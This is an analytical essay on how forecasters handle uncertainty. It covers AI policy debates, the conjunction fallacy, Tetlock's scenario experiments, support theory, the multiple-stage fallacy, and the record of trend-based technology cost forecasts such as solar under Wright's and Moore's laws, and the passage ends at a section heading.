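In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, computer scientists Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) propose a way to prepare for AI without relying on a detailed forecast. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the models improve.

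Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks. They want to ask which parts of drug testing could safely become faster, whereas some people assume that superintelligence will remove such obstacles and others treat them as the end of the discussion. Two of them had already argued, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that people should think of AI as they do of electricity or the internet, which changed the world without acting like a separate species.

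They also want society to become better able to withstand harm and recover from it. They call this resilience the most neglected defence against AI's risks. Since they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they don't want safety to depend only on making each model behave well or on keeping models out of the wrong hands.

Building resilience still requires a forecast, because somebody has to decide what society should be resilient against. Britain spent a great deal on resilience in the 1930s. By the end of 1937 it had made 19.5 million containers for gas masks, and most of its early civil defence handbooks dealt with gas. Germany never dropped gas on Britain. The masks may have helped to deter it, but Britain also needed places to sleep for people who had lost their homes.

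The best answer is to prepare in ways that would help in many different futures. A fire brigade needs to know roughly how many fires to expect, but not who will start them. Hospital beds are useful after either a bombing or an epidemic. Planning spare capacity requires a much less specific forecast than planning for one particular attack.

Even general capacity can make things worse. Wiblin argues in *Making sense of long term indirect effects* that making people more capable clearly helps against natural dangers such as asteroids and diseases, but less clearly against dangers from other people. Education helps people create problems as well as solve them. Someone who wants AI to strengthen society's defences therefore has to predict whether it will help defenders more than attackers.

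Organisations that are slow to adopt AI will probably also be slow to protect themselves against it. A hospital may need years to replace its computer systems, while a criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out. Kapoor and colleagues could reply that this is why reform should begin now. That is a good reply, but it means acting before the evidence about particular harms is available.

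### When waiting for evidence fails

In Overcoming Bias' *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, Hanson argues for waiting because people have usually learned to control a technology by studying how it works in detail, and because money saved now will pay for more study later. Waiting is sensible if a problem grows slowly enough for people to respond after they see it.

Suppose people notice a problem when it is a tenth of the size at which it becomes a disaster. It has a little over three doublings to go. If it doubles every year, they have about three years and four months. If it doubles every four months, they have about thirteen months. A government that needs two years to respond has time to wait in the first case but not in the second. To choose between waiting and acting now, it needs an estimate of the growth rate, even if it has no idea how the problem will develop in detail.

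Kapoor and colleagues try to address this by looking for early warnings. Many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will automate AI research. Most tests of this ability use tasks whose answers a computer can check, so Kapoor and colleagues test AI on long, messy, open-ended work. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The team plans to repeat the tests regularly as models improve.

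Regular testing is better than waiting for something to go wrong because it can correct a forecast while there is still time to act. It works only if someone has decided beforehand what result would count as a warning and how to respond. Planners in London received the Barcelona figures before the war but did not visibly change their plans.

Some changes also cannot be undone. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, cannot recall every copy. Erdil doubts that anyone could use AI to keep society's values unchanged for millions of years, since nothing like that has ever happened and values tend to drift. But a lack of past cases is weak evidence about a new kind of technology, and if he is wrong, people will not be able to learn from the mistake. He does want people to build the ability to intervene later, but he told Patel that he didn't know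 how.

### Confidence about full automation

Erdil and Besiroglu have much less doubt about where AI is heading. They expect explosive economic growth, and they call full automation inevitable in the essay they co-wrote on the fixed order of technologies.

These views are compatible if the endpoint is easier to predict than the path. Economic incentives might make full automation very likely even if nobody can say which policies will help along the way. But many people in the 1930s were just as sure about the bomber, and they too reasoned from the advantages of a new technology. Erdil and Besiroglu could say that they are generalising from experience, since incentives have shaped economies for centuries. However, no economy has had machines that could do every job, so they are still reasoning well beyond what anyone has observed.

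Erdil revises his views as evidence arrives. In the podcast with Barnett, he said he had shortened his estimate of when AI could do any remote job from 40 years away to 30. Barnett asked whether someone who keeps revising in the same direction should make a larger revision at once. Erdil replied that he had not revised often enough to show a bias. Learning from events may keep a forecaster's views tied to the evidence, but those views can repeatedly lag behind during a long acceleration.

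The tension is greatest in their case for speed. Erdil told Patel that each year of delay might lead to 100 million deaths or more, because AI would bring medical advances. That looks too high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes. He also said it was unclear whether going faster would make a disaster more or less likely, so the decision should rest on the benefits to people alive today. But if his date of 2045 is right, those benefits are about twenty years away, and he is predicting them mostly by reasoning.

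## Whether added detail makes a forecast more or less accurate

Every step a forecaster adds to a path can only lower the chance that the whole path comes true. If a path has ten independent steps, each 90% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The steps of a real scenario usually depend on one another, though. Suppose a scenario follows a new technology through ten steps, all of which are easier if investors stay enthusiastic. In half of possible worlds they do, and each step has a 98% chance. In the other half they lose interest, and each step has an 82% chance. A step still has a 90% chance on average, but the chance of all ten is now

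½ × 0.98¹⁰ + ½ × 0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.41 + 0.07 = 0.48

The path becomes likelier because each success is evidence that investors are enthusiastic. The tenth step has a 90% chance at the start and a 95% chance after nine successes. But dependence cannot raise the chance of the whole path above 90%, since a path cannot be likelier than any one of its steps. Dependence can also make a path less likely. If two steps compete for the same money, success in one makes the other harder, and the chance of all ten may be below 35%.

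### Why a longer story can seem likelier

People who judge a story as a whole often think added detail makes it more likely, though it can't. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) reports an experiment with 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the superpowers would suspend relations. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

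The second figure should have been the lower one, because any future with both events is also a future with a diplomatic break. Under the conjunction rule, P(A and B) can never exceed P(B). The forecasters made a similar mistake about oil. They gave a 30% fall in American oil consumption a 0.22% chance, but gave the same fall combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices a 0.36% chance.

Each forecaster saw only one version of a question, so none contradicted themselves. The experiment also doesn't show which group's estimate for the diplomatic break was less accurate. Poland was under martial law at the time, and mentioning an invasion may have reminded the second group of a danger the first had overlooked. If so, 0.14% may have been too low. Neither event happened, but one year is too little evidence to determine whether 0.14% or 0.47% was the right figure.

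However, people make the same error even when they see both statements side by side, so forgetting a possibility cannot explain it. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student had cared deeply about discrimination. They asked 142 undergraduates whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller. Expertise in the subject did not help much. When 103 doctors ranked the symptoms a patient might have, they judged an unusual symptom less likely than the same symptom combined with a common one in an average of 91% of direct comparisons.

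Tversky and Kahneman argue that people make this error because they judge a description by how well it fits what they know instead of by how many cases it covers. When the researchers left out Linda's biography and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the conjunction rule.

The details in a scenario usually fit together because one helps cause another. In another experiment, researchers asked 115 students about Mr F., a man picked at random from a health survey. 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than simply to have had a heart attack. When the question combined Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated man, Mr G., the share making this error halved to 29%. Age helps explain a heart attack only if both belong to the same man. Scenario writers try to make each event follow naturally from the one before, and the better they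 do this, the more likely readers are to overestimate the scenario's probability.

Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce the error, and they acknowledged that their results therefore don't measure how often people make it outside the laboratory. Statistical training helped when the comparison was obvious. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, only 36% got the Linda question wrong.

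The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer went further, arguing that many such biases disappear when people think about frequencies instead of probabilities, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. Tversky and Kahneman's own results partly support him. When they asked students what percentage of men in the survey had had heart attacks, and what percentage were over 55 and had had heart attacks, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group. When they asked for the number of men out of 100 instead, only 25% did. A forecaster can use the same method by imagining a hundred versions of next year and counting those with a diplomatic break, but the counts are still guesses because nobody can survey those years.

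### Tetlock's scenario exercises

A forecaster might write several scenarios, since one vivid story can mislead. Scenario consultants recommend this as a cure for overconfidence because it makes clients imagine futures they would otherwise dismiss. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested the idea on political experts and described the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*.

According to the economist Bryan Caplan, writing on Econlib (2006), participants in the experiments imagined various ways Canada might break apart and various futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave the possible outcomes added up to about 100%. Afterwards, nearly every outcome seemed more likely to them, and the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158%.

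Tetlock's explanation was that the experts made each story more specific as they worked on it. For example, Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces stay close to Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. By then, the experts have to make an effort to remember other possible outcomes, including Canada staying together.

Tetlock compared specialists with "dilettantes", educated professionals judging a subject outside their field. He also distinguished hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big theory, from foxes, who use many ideas and criticise their own. Foxes were better forecasters in most of his research, but they did worse when asked to imagine scenarios. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, a review that shares the book's title, reports that imagining a scenario made it seem more likely, and that this effect was larger for foxes than for hedgehogs, for specialists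 than for dilettantes, and for stories that involved change. Adding detail made their judgments less coherent. The effect was strongest for foxes thinking about their own specialism, presumably because they had the knowledge to fill in a story and were willing to take it seriously.

When Tetlock pointed out that the numbers were inconsistent, hedgehogs tended to return to the forecasts they had made before the exercise, while foxes tended to move towards the proportions they had reached during it.

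In an invented example, a forecaster starts with an 80% chance that Canada stays together and a 20% chance that it breaks up. After imagining several kinds of break-up in detail, she gives 75% to staying together and a total of 83% to the break-ups, which adds up to 158%. She can make her figures consistent by dividing each one by 1.58, but the chance of a break-up is then 53%, more than double her original estimate, even though she has learned nothing new about Canada.

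It is clearer that the exercises made forecasts incoherent than that they made them less accurate. Caplan notes that the experts raised their probabilities for events that did not happen. But Quebec's voters rejected independence by little more than one percentage point in 1995, so it was reasonable for a forecaster to take that possibility seriously. LeCompte describes the evidence of lost accuracy as limited.

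The same problem affects other forecasts of rare events. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) revisited experts' answers from 1988 and 1997 to questions about borders and nuclear weapons. The experts' advantage would have been larger if Iran had acquired nuclear weapons before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war.

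### Support theory

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered a general explanation for totals above 100% in 1994. Under their *support theory*, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some support, s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

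P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A can happen in two ways that exclude each other, A₁ and A₂, then

s(A) ≤ s(A₁) + s(A₂)

Spelling out the ways an event could happen, which Tversky and Koehler called unpacking, tends to raise the event's support. It brings to mind possibilities that a general description leaves out and makes the others more vivid. If "Canada breaks up" has a support of 1 and "Canada stays together" has a support of 4, the break-up gets a probability of 1/5, or 20%. If unpacking the break-up into three routes raises its support to 2, its probability rises to 2/6, or 33%.

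This also explains why probabilities can add up to 158%. With only two outcomes, the formula makes them add up to 100%. With more than two, people who judge the outcomes one at a time unpack the one they are judging and lump the others together as "anything else", so they give each outcome too high a probability. The inequality also allows s(A) to be lower than s(A₁) alone, which would be the error that the Istanbul forecasters made.

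Unpacking can make a forecast more or less accurate. In one of Tversky and Koehler's studies, students put the chance that an American death was due to natural causes at 58%. Students who judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately gave figures that added up to 73%. The true figure is above 90%, so the separate judgements were closer. But unpacking also raised the estimate for accidents, murders and other unnatural deaths, which was already much too high.

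A forecaster should therefore break down the alternatives into specific cases as carefully as the main event. Scenario writers rarely do this. It is easier to write a detailed account of Canada falling apart than of Canada carrying on much as before, though there may be many more ways for the country to carry on.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Readers who know about these experiments may make the opposite mistake and be too suspicious of detail. Yudkowsky once used the Istanbul result to warn people about futurists, and in *Conjunction Fallacy* he invited readers to count the details in their favourite futurist's predictions. In 2016 he was worried that some people had taken this warning too far.

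Yudkowsky's example in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy* was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination for president. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which made the overall chance a little under 2% (0.5⁶). By the following March Trump had survived four of them. Yudkowsky pointed out that Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, whereas prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump won the nomination.

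One surprise doesn't refute a 2% forecast, but the gap between 25% and 74% is stronger evidence of a flaw. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably much stronger than Silver thought in August, and the chances he originally gave for the last two stages should have reflected that.

Yudkowsky describes a *multiple-stage fallacy*, in which someone splits an event into many stages, gives each a probability and multiplies them, and the resulting figure is too low. He identifies three causes.

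The most important is using the wrong probabilities. The chance of three events together is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

so the forecaster has to imagine that A and B have already happened before judging C. People find this hard even when they know the rule. In the example with the investors, someone who forgot to do it would multiply ten 90% chances and get 35% instead of 48%.

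The second is treating a stage as necessary when it can be bypassed. If a technology could succeed by any of three independent routes, each with a 20% chance, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, but a critic who examined only one route would estimate 20%.

People avoid extreme probabilities, perhaps because they have read about overconfidence. If ten stages each have a 95% chance, given the earlier ones, the chance of all ten is 60%. Someone who cautiously says 85% for each gets 20%. Adding more nearly certain stages lowers the estimate further, and a sceptic can always think of more.

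Yudkowsky also criticised the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work. Cryonics is the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that someone will be able to revive them, and Kaufman had divided his estimate into about 30 things that could go wrong. His figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. One reader pointed out that if they did go well, a likely explanation would be that cryonics had become large and successful, which would also make someone more likely to develop a way to revive people. To get the later probabilities right, Kaufman would have had to work through the consequences of every earlier surprise.

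Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), and another reader thought his reply showed that he had not made these mistakes. Several readers disliked the word "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss any calculation with many stages without finding an error in it. One reader, who took part in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study that Tetlock helped run, said its best forecasters used such calculations all the time.

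They were right to object to the name, because multiplying correct conditional probabilities is valid. The low result stands unless a critic can identify a stage that isn't necessary or a probability that is too low given the earlier stages.

Multiplying the probabilities of each stage in a forecast gives only the probability of that particular path. A reader who does this for the steps of *AI 2027* and gets one in a million has learned almost nothing about whether AI will take over AI research, since that could happen in many other ways.

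### Breaking an estimate into parts

Researchers have also tested decomposition on quantities. To estimate how many cigarettes people in a country smoke in a year, someone could guess the total or multiply the population by the share of people who smoke and the average number each smoker smokes per year.

In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong published experiments in which 280 people made 1,078 estimates for ten problems. Breaking a problem into parts improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it. Otherwise, it often made the estimates worse.

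This roughly matches the arithmetic. Suppose people are typically wrong by a factor of two on each of three components, and the errors are unrelated. Some of the errors cancel, so the product is typically wrong by a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, rather than eight. Decomposition therefore helps if a direct guess would be wrong by more than a factor of 3.3. That is likely for a number in the billions that nobody has thought about before, but not for one that people already know fairly well.

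But if a forecaster estimates each of ten stages at 90% of its correct probability, the errors compound instead of cancelling, and the final estimate is only 35% of what it should be.

Decomposition can make people more consistent even if it doesn't make them more accurate. In the survey about heart attacks, Tversky and Kahneman asked another group of students to estimate the percentage of men over 55 before estimating the percentage who were both over 55 and had had heart attacks. The error rate fell from 65% to 31%. When they also asked for numbers of men instead of percentages, it fell to 11%. A scenario writer could do something similar by estimating the chance of each event before combining the events into a story.

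### Recent experiments on scenarios

The best evidence that scenarios can help comes from the Good Judgment Project, which ran a forecasting tournament on world events. The project trained people in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development, for less than an hour a year (Collins, *Better forecasting*). *Using Scenarios to Forecast Outcomes of a Refugee Crisis* (Wicke, Dhami and colleagues, 2019) summarises two papers from the project, by Barbara Mellers and others (2014) and Welton Chang and others (2016). Both found that scenario training improved people's Brier scores.

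The training differed from Tetlock's earlier exercises with Canada and Japan, which may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. It taught people to imagine more possibilities, but it also warned them against the errors that the earlier exercises had produced. They learned to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%, to avoid predicting too much change, and to look for the main causes. The results show that people can learn to use scenarios safely, but not how much of the improvement came from the scenarios and how much from the warning.

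In December 2015, Wicke and colleagues asked 40 Turkish students to imagine that Turkey had banned Syrian refugees from entering, and to write about what might follow within six months. Turkey made such a decision a few weeks later, so the researchers could compare the scenarios with what happened. The students' first scenarios contained 176 forecasts, of which 44% came true.

Wicke and colleagues consider writing scenarios a reasonable way to make forecasts, but this is hard to judge because no other group of students made forecasts without scenarios to compare with the 44%. More than three quarters of the forecasts were general, such as that the ban might affect the unemployment rate. The students also gave no probabilities, so the study can't show whether writing the scenarios made them overconfident.

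A second scenario may overcorrect for the first. Wicke and colleagues, who include Dilek Önkal, cite 2017 work by Önkal and others which found that people who read another scenario could move their forecasts too far toward it.

Business research has mostly measured decisions instead of accuracy. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran three experiments in which experts judged long-term investments in their own field. Using several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. They became keener on an investment if it was useful in the scenario they had worked with, and less keen if it wasn't. Afterwards they were also more inclined to choose flexible investments.

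It is sensible to prefer flexibility after seeing that the future could go several ways. But the other result suggests that whoever picks the scenarios can influence which investments look good. *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, the same researchers' article for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reported that the few experiments on scenario planning had reached conflicting conclusions.

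These findings may conflict partly because the participants did different things. Tetlock's experts imagined futures and then gave probabilities, while the tournament forecasters had learned to check their probabilities. *AI 2027* drew on months of work on a single scenario with a team of critics. Nobody in these studies did that, so their results may not show whether detail makes such a project more or less accurate.

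### Two uses of detail

The effect of added detail depends on what the forecaster wants from it. If a forecaster claims that everything in a scenario will happen, each added event makes the forecast less likely to be right. The detail may still be worth including. Tversky and Kahneman note that a forecast of inflation between 6% and 9% can be more valuable than one between 3% and 12%, even though it is more likely to be wrong. But the writer should recognize this tradeoff, and a reader who finds the longer version more convincing has mistaken a less likely scenario for a more likely one.

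Forecasters can also use detail to check an existing forecast for errors. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination, showing that an outcome is feasible and setting limits on its probability, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to estimate probabilities.

The question about Poland shows how a scenario can set a lower limit on a forecast. A forecaster in 1982 might give a diplomatic break in 1983 a 0.14% chance. She then writes a scenario in which the Soviet Union invades Poland first, which leads her to estimate a 1% chance of an invasion and a 40% chance of a break if one happens. Together, these estimates imply at least a 0.4% chance of a break, since a break could also happen without an invasion. This contradicts her original forecast, so either that forecast was too low or at least one of the new estimates is too high.

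She should not conclude that the invasion and the break together are more likely than the break alone. If she keeps both new numbers, she has to raise her forecast for the break above 0.4%. The 1% has to come from evidence outside the story, such as the Soviet record in Eastern Europe or reports of troop movements, because describing an invasion in more detail gives her no evidence about whether the Soviet Union is planning one.

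A detailed scenario can help identify problems even if the whole story is very improbable. The AI Futures Project's treaty scenario had little chance of coming true in every detail, but the lack of a way to check for cheating would be a problem for many other treaties too.

A discovery is hard to tell from a vivid impression, since both make an event seem more likely. A forecaster can write down a probability before starting the story and, if it has changed by the end, try to name the fact or assumption that changed it. If she can name one, she has a reason to keep the new figure; otherwise she should go back to the old one, as Tetlock's hedgehogs did.

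## How well trends have predicted past technologies

Researchers test trends on past data by hindcasting, which means hiding the later years of a data series, extending the earlier years by a fixed rule, and comparing the result with what happened. They have used it mostly on two rules for how the cost of a technology falls.

Under *Moore's law*, in its general form, cost falls by the same percentage every year:

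C(t) = C₀e^(−at)

Here C₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and a is the rate of decline. The name comes from Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, who noticed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the doubling time to two years.

Under *Wright's law*, cost falls by a fixed fraction each time cumulative output doubles, whether that takes one year or ten. Cumulative output means every unit anyone has ever made. The engineer Theodore Wright published the rule in 1936 after studying the cost of building aeroplanes, and Ford's Model T followed it quite well too, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010). The formula is:

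C(x) = C₁x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative output and C₁ is the cost of the first unit. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

Suppose a device costs $100 once its makers have produced 1,000, and each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20% (w = 0.32). Under Wright's law, it will cost $80 after 2,000 devices, $64 after 4,000 and $51 after 8,000. If cumulative output doubles every three years, reaching 8,000 takes nine years, and Moore's law with a 7.2% annual decline gives the same costs on the same dates. But if the next doubling takes ten years, the device will then cost $41 under Wright's law and $24 under Moore's.

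The difference matters to a government deciding whether to subsidise a new technology, because buying more of it brings the cost down sooner under Wright's law but not under Moore's law, where the cost falls at the same rate however much people buy.

### Testing the two laws

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested Wright's law, Moore's law and four other formulas on 62 technologies, ranging from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's close behind. The choice of technology affected the errors about ten times as much as the choice of formula.

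The two laws performed so similarly because the output of almost every technology in the sample had grown roughly exponentially, as in the first nine years of the example above. In *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), their errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size. A government therefore can't use these tests to judge whether its subsidies would work.

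Wright's law also had an advantage in the hindcasts because they used manufacturers' actual later output. Someone forecasting the cost of solar panels in 2040 has to predict how many panels manufacturers will have made by then.

More complicated formulas did worse. One by the economist William Nordhaus combined the two laws and fitted the known years well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) reports a similar result for predictions of which technological capabilities would advance in a given year. One model used only four facts about each capability's past advances. Adding twenty indicators about the products on the market made its predictions less accurate in most of the 19 test years, and made its high probabilities too high.

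This is evidence against the idea that knowing more about a technology must improve a forecast of it. However, a statistical model with twenty extra variables is a poor proxy for an engineer who understands why costs are falling. The model may have too few cases to estimate the effect of each variable.

### How errors grow with time

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out a margin of error for cost forecasts by treating the logarithm of cost as a *random walk with drift*. Each year the log cost changes by a fixed average amount, the drift, plus a random shock. The effects of shocks last, so if a shortage of materials makes solar panels more expensive this year, the forecaster starts from the higher price and does not expect it to return to the earlier trend.

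Suppose a forecaster measures the drift from m past yearly changes and looks T years ahead. If K² is the variance of one year's shock, the variance of the error in the log cost is about:

K²(T + T²/m)

The T term comes from the T future shocks, which are independent and each have variance K², so their sum has variance TK². The other term comes from not knowing the true drift. The forecaster estimates it by averaging m noisy changes, and this average has variance K²/m. An error in the drift repeats every year, so after T years it is T times as large and its variance is T² times as large. The two terms add because the past shocks that distorted the drift estimate are independent of the future ones.

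Misjudging the past trend and random shocks after the forecast is made contribute equally to forecast error when the forecast looks as many years ahead as there are years of data. With ten years of data, a forecast twenty years ahead is therefore more likely to go badly wrong because the trend was misjudged than because of later shocks.

Solar modules, the panels without their wiring and installation, cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. Over the previous 33 years their log cost had fallen by about 0.10 a year, with a typical shock of 0.15. For 2030, T is 17, so the calculation is:

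- best forecast: 0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) ≈ $0.15 per watt
- standard error: 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33) ≈ 0.76

Two standard errors either way means multiplying or dividing by e^1.52, or about 4.6, which gives a range from 3 cents to 69 cents.

Real errors were larger than this. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the shocks don't cancel as fast as independent ones would. Farmer and Lafond found that ignoring this made the predicted squared errors too small by about half. With their correction, the range for 2030 widens to between roughly 2 cents and $1.20, and there is about a 5% chance that modules will cost more than they did in 2013.

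The method was tested with more than 6,000 hindcasts for 53 technologies, using only five yearly changes to forecast up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the forecast horizon at about the rate the formula implies. Using more past data improved the forecasts, as expected if the trends are stable. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though there was less data at those horizons.

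These forecasts required no knowledge of what engineers were doing. Some technologies did suddenly change course, but not often enough or by enough to make the method useless. This is strong evidence for forecasting the cost of an established, improving technology ten years ahead by extending the trend and giving a wide range.

### Solar power

In 1956, a watt of solar capacity cost $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 the price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330. Official modellers mostly assumed that progress would slow, rather than extending this trend.

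Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. They came from nine teams who build the large energy models used in climate policy. Not one was high enough:

| | Yearly fall in cost | Fall over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection | 2.6% | 23% |
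| Limit that no projection reached | 6% | 46% |
| What happened | 15% | 80% |

The modellers say these figures are projections rather than forecasts. But governments plan with them, and Way and colleagues found that the figures consistently erred in the same direction. The International Energy Agency, which advises governments, also overestimated solar costs year after year, even in its most optimistic scenarios. A 2010 forecast of 2020 costs that used only Wright's law was far more accurate.

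Many of the energy models included Wright's law, but their builders limited its effect. These models select the cheapest technologies, so once solar becomes cheap, they add more of it, which lowers its cost further. Modeled solar capacity soon grows faster than any real industry could build it. To prevent this, the builders capped solar's growth rate and set a floor on its cost. Real costs then fell below one floor after another. The builders had a sensible reason to add limits, but no good evidence for where to set them.

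Experts may also have been afraid of looking foolish. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years, as happened with solar.

The agency and the modellers underestimated installations as well. The energy supplied by solar panels grew by an average of 44% a year for thirty years, doubling about every 23 months. Farmer and Lafond noted that if this trend continued, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027, whereas in an International Energy Agency scenario favourable to renewables it would supply only 16% of electricity in 2050. In 2024 solar supplied about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use. Extending the trend therefore produced a forecast that was much too high, although the agency's scenario will probably turn out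 too low. Farmer and Lafond had warned that output departs from exponential growth more readily than cost does.

This makes Wright's law harder to use for real forecasts. When Way and colleagues tested a version of it with error ranges, they too used the actual installations instead of predicting them. Most of the later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. Forecasts for electrolysers, machines that make hydrogen from water, were less accurate because the record was short and erratic.

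Forecasters can also disagree about whose output to count. A maker of one type of electrolyser may learn a lot from factories making another type, or very little. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) shows that different reasonable choices lead to quite different cost projections, even if everyone agrees how much each doubling saves.

### Experts against trend models

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way and two colleagues checked two sets of forecasts for six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. One set came from experts, and the other came from versions of Moore's and Wright's laws.

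The models' medians were closer to the true cost than the experts' for five of the six technologies, and their ranges contained it much more often, partly because experts tended to give narrower ranges. But the models were also too pessimistic about five of the six. Costs were falling faster than they had in the past, probably because many governments were supporting clean energy at once.

Six related technologies over at most ten years is a small sample. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* says its results don't show that models beat experts in general. The models also need past data to extrapolate from, so when a technology is too new to have sold much, forecasters may have only experts to rely on.

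### Were the tested technologies chosen for success?

Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and sugar, because their costs had not clearly fallen. They were open about this choice, which fit their aim of studying technologies that improve. But they used the whole record to decide which technologies were improving, and a forecaster in 1965 could not have seen the later years and would not have known to leave out nuclear power.

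The availability of data also determined which technologies got into the databases. Nagy and colleagues needed at least ten years of figures for both cost and output, and people seldom collect such figures for products that fail within a few years.

According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal costs about what it did in 1890, and carbon capture, which removes carbon dioxide from exhaust gases, has not become cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. The tests support extending a cost decline that is already well under way, but they are much weaker evidence that a new technology's costs will begin to fall steadily.

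Forecasters underestimated the cost of nuclear power because they trusted a general belief that new technologies get cheaper and ignored nuclear power's own cost record. In the 1970s, nuclear power was growing about as fast as solar did later, so Wright's law would have implied rapidly falling costs. Instead, the cost of electricity from new American plants doubled or tripled, and for decades official and industry forecasts were about three times too low. Extending the cost record would have produced better forecasts, because costs were already rising.

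### Trends that stopped

Aircraft speed is a harder case for trend forecasters, because past growth was a misleading guide to later speeds. Airliners flew at under 200 miles per hour in the 1930s and close to 600 by the end of the 1950s, but today's are no faster than those of 1960. In *Future Shock* (1970), Alvin Toffler used the speed of travel as an example of accelerating change. Concorde began carrying passengers at twice the speed of sound in 1976, but airlines bought very few and retired the last in 2003.

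Some of the reasons were foreseeable. Drag rises sharply near the speed of sound, and faster aircraft make a sonic boom that people on the ground dislike. Each doubling of speed also saved passengers less time than the one before. On a 3,000-mile journey, going from 100 to 200 miles per hour saves 15 hours, but going from 600 to 1,200 saves only two and a half. Jets had replaced propellers, much as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, but flying faster still was not worth the money.

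But many well-informed people ignored these signs. Britain and France agreed to build Concorde in 1962, and the American government funded work on a rival supersonic airliner until 1971.

The length of the record also would not have shown which trend would continue. In 1967 aircraft had been getting faster for more than sixty years, while integrated circuits were less than ten years old. Aircraft speed should have been the safer trend to extrapolate, according to the formula for forecast errors.

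With coal-fired electricity, there was a clearer sign that the cost would stop falling. Power stations became cheaper to build for much of the twentieth century, but coal did not become cheaper. Fuel is now about 40% of the total cost, so even free power stations that needed no staff could not reduce the cost of electricity by more than 60% unless they also burned less coal. The total cost fell steadily, but someone who divided it into parts could have predicted that it would level off.

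Another possible sign is how standardised a product is. Factories make identical solar panels by the million and can improve the process every month. A nuclear plant takes years to build and usually has to suit its site, so its builders have few chances to learn from earlier ones. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes how Sievert and colleagues turned this idea into a forecasting method in 2024. They asked experts to rate how complex a technology's design was and how much customisation it needed, then used the ratings to estimate how fast costs would fall. For onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, between 83% and 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with actual costs. This suggests that experts can provide useful information about a technology even when their cost forecasts are poor. But the experts already knew how those three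 had turned out, so the method still needs to be tested on technologies that are new now.

A forecaster can also take warnings too seriously. Energy modelers wrongly thought solar costs would not fall below a certain level, and people have wrongly announced the end of Moore's law many times. In hindsight, it is easy to find a warning for every trend that stopped and to forget the same warnings about trends that continued. Nobody has yet listed warning signs in advance for a large number of technologies and counted how often the trends then stopped.

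### The semiconductor roadmap

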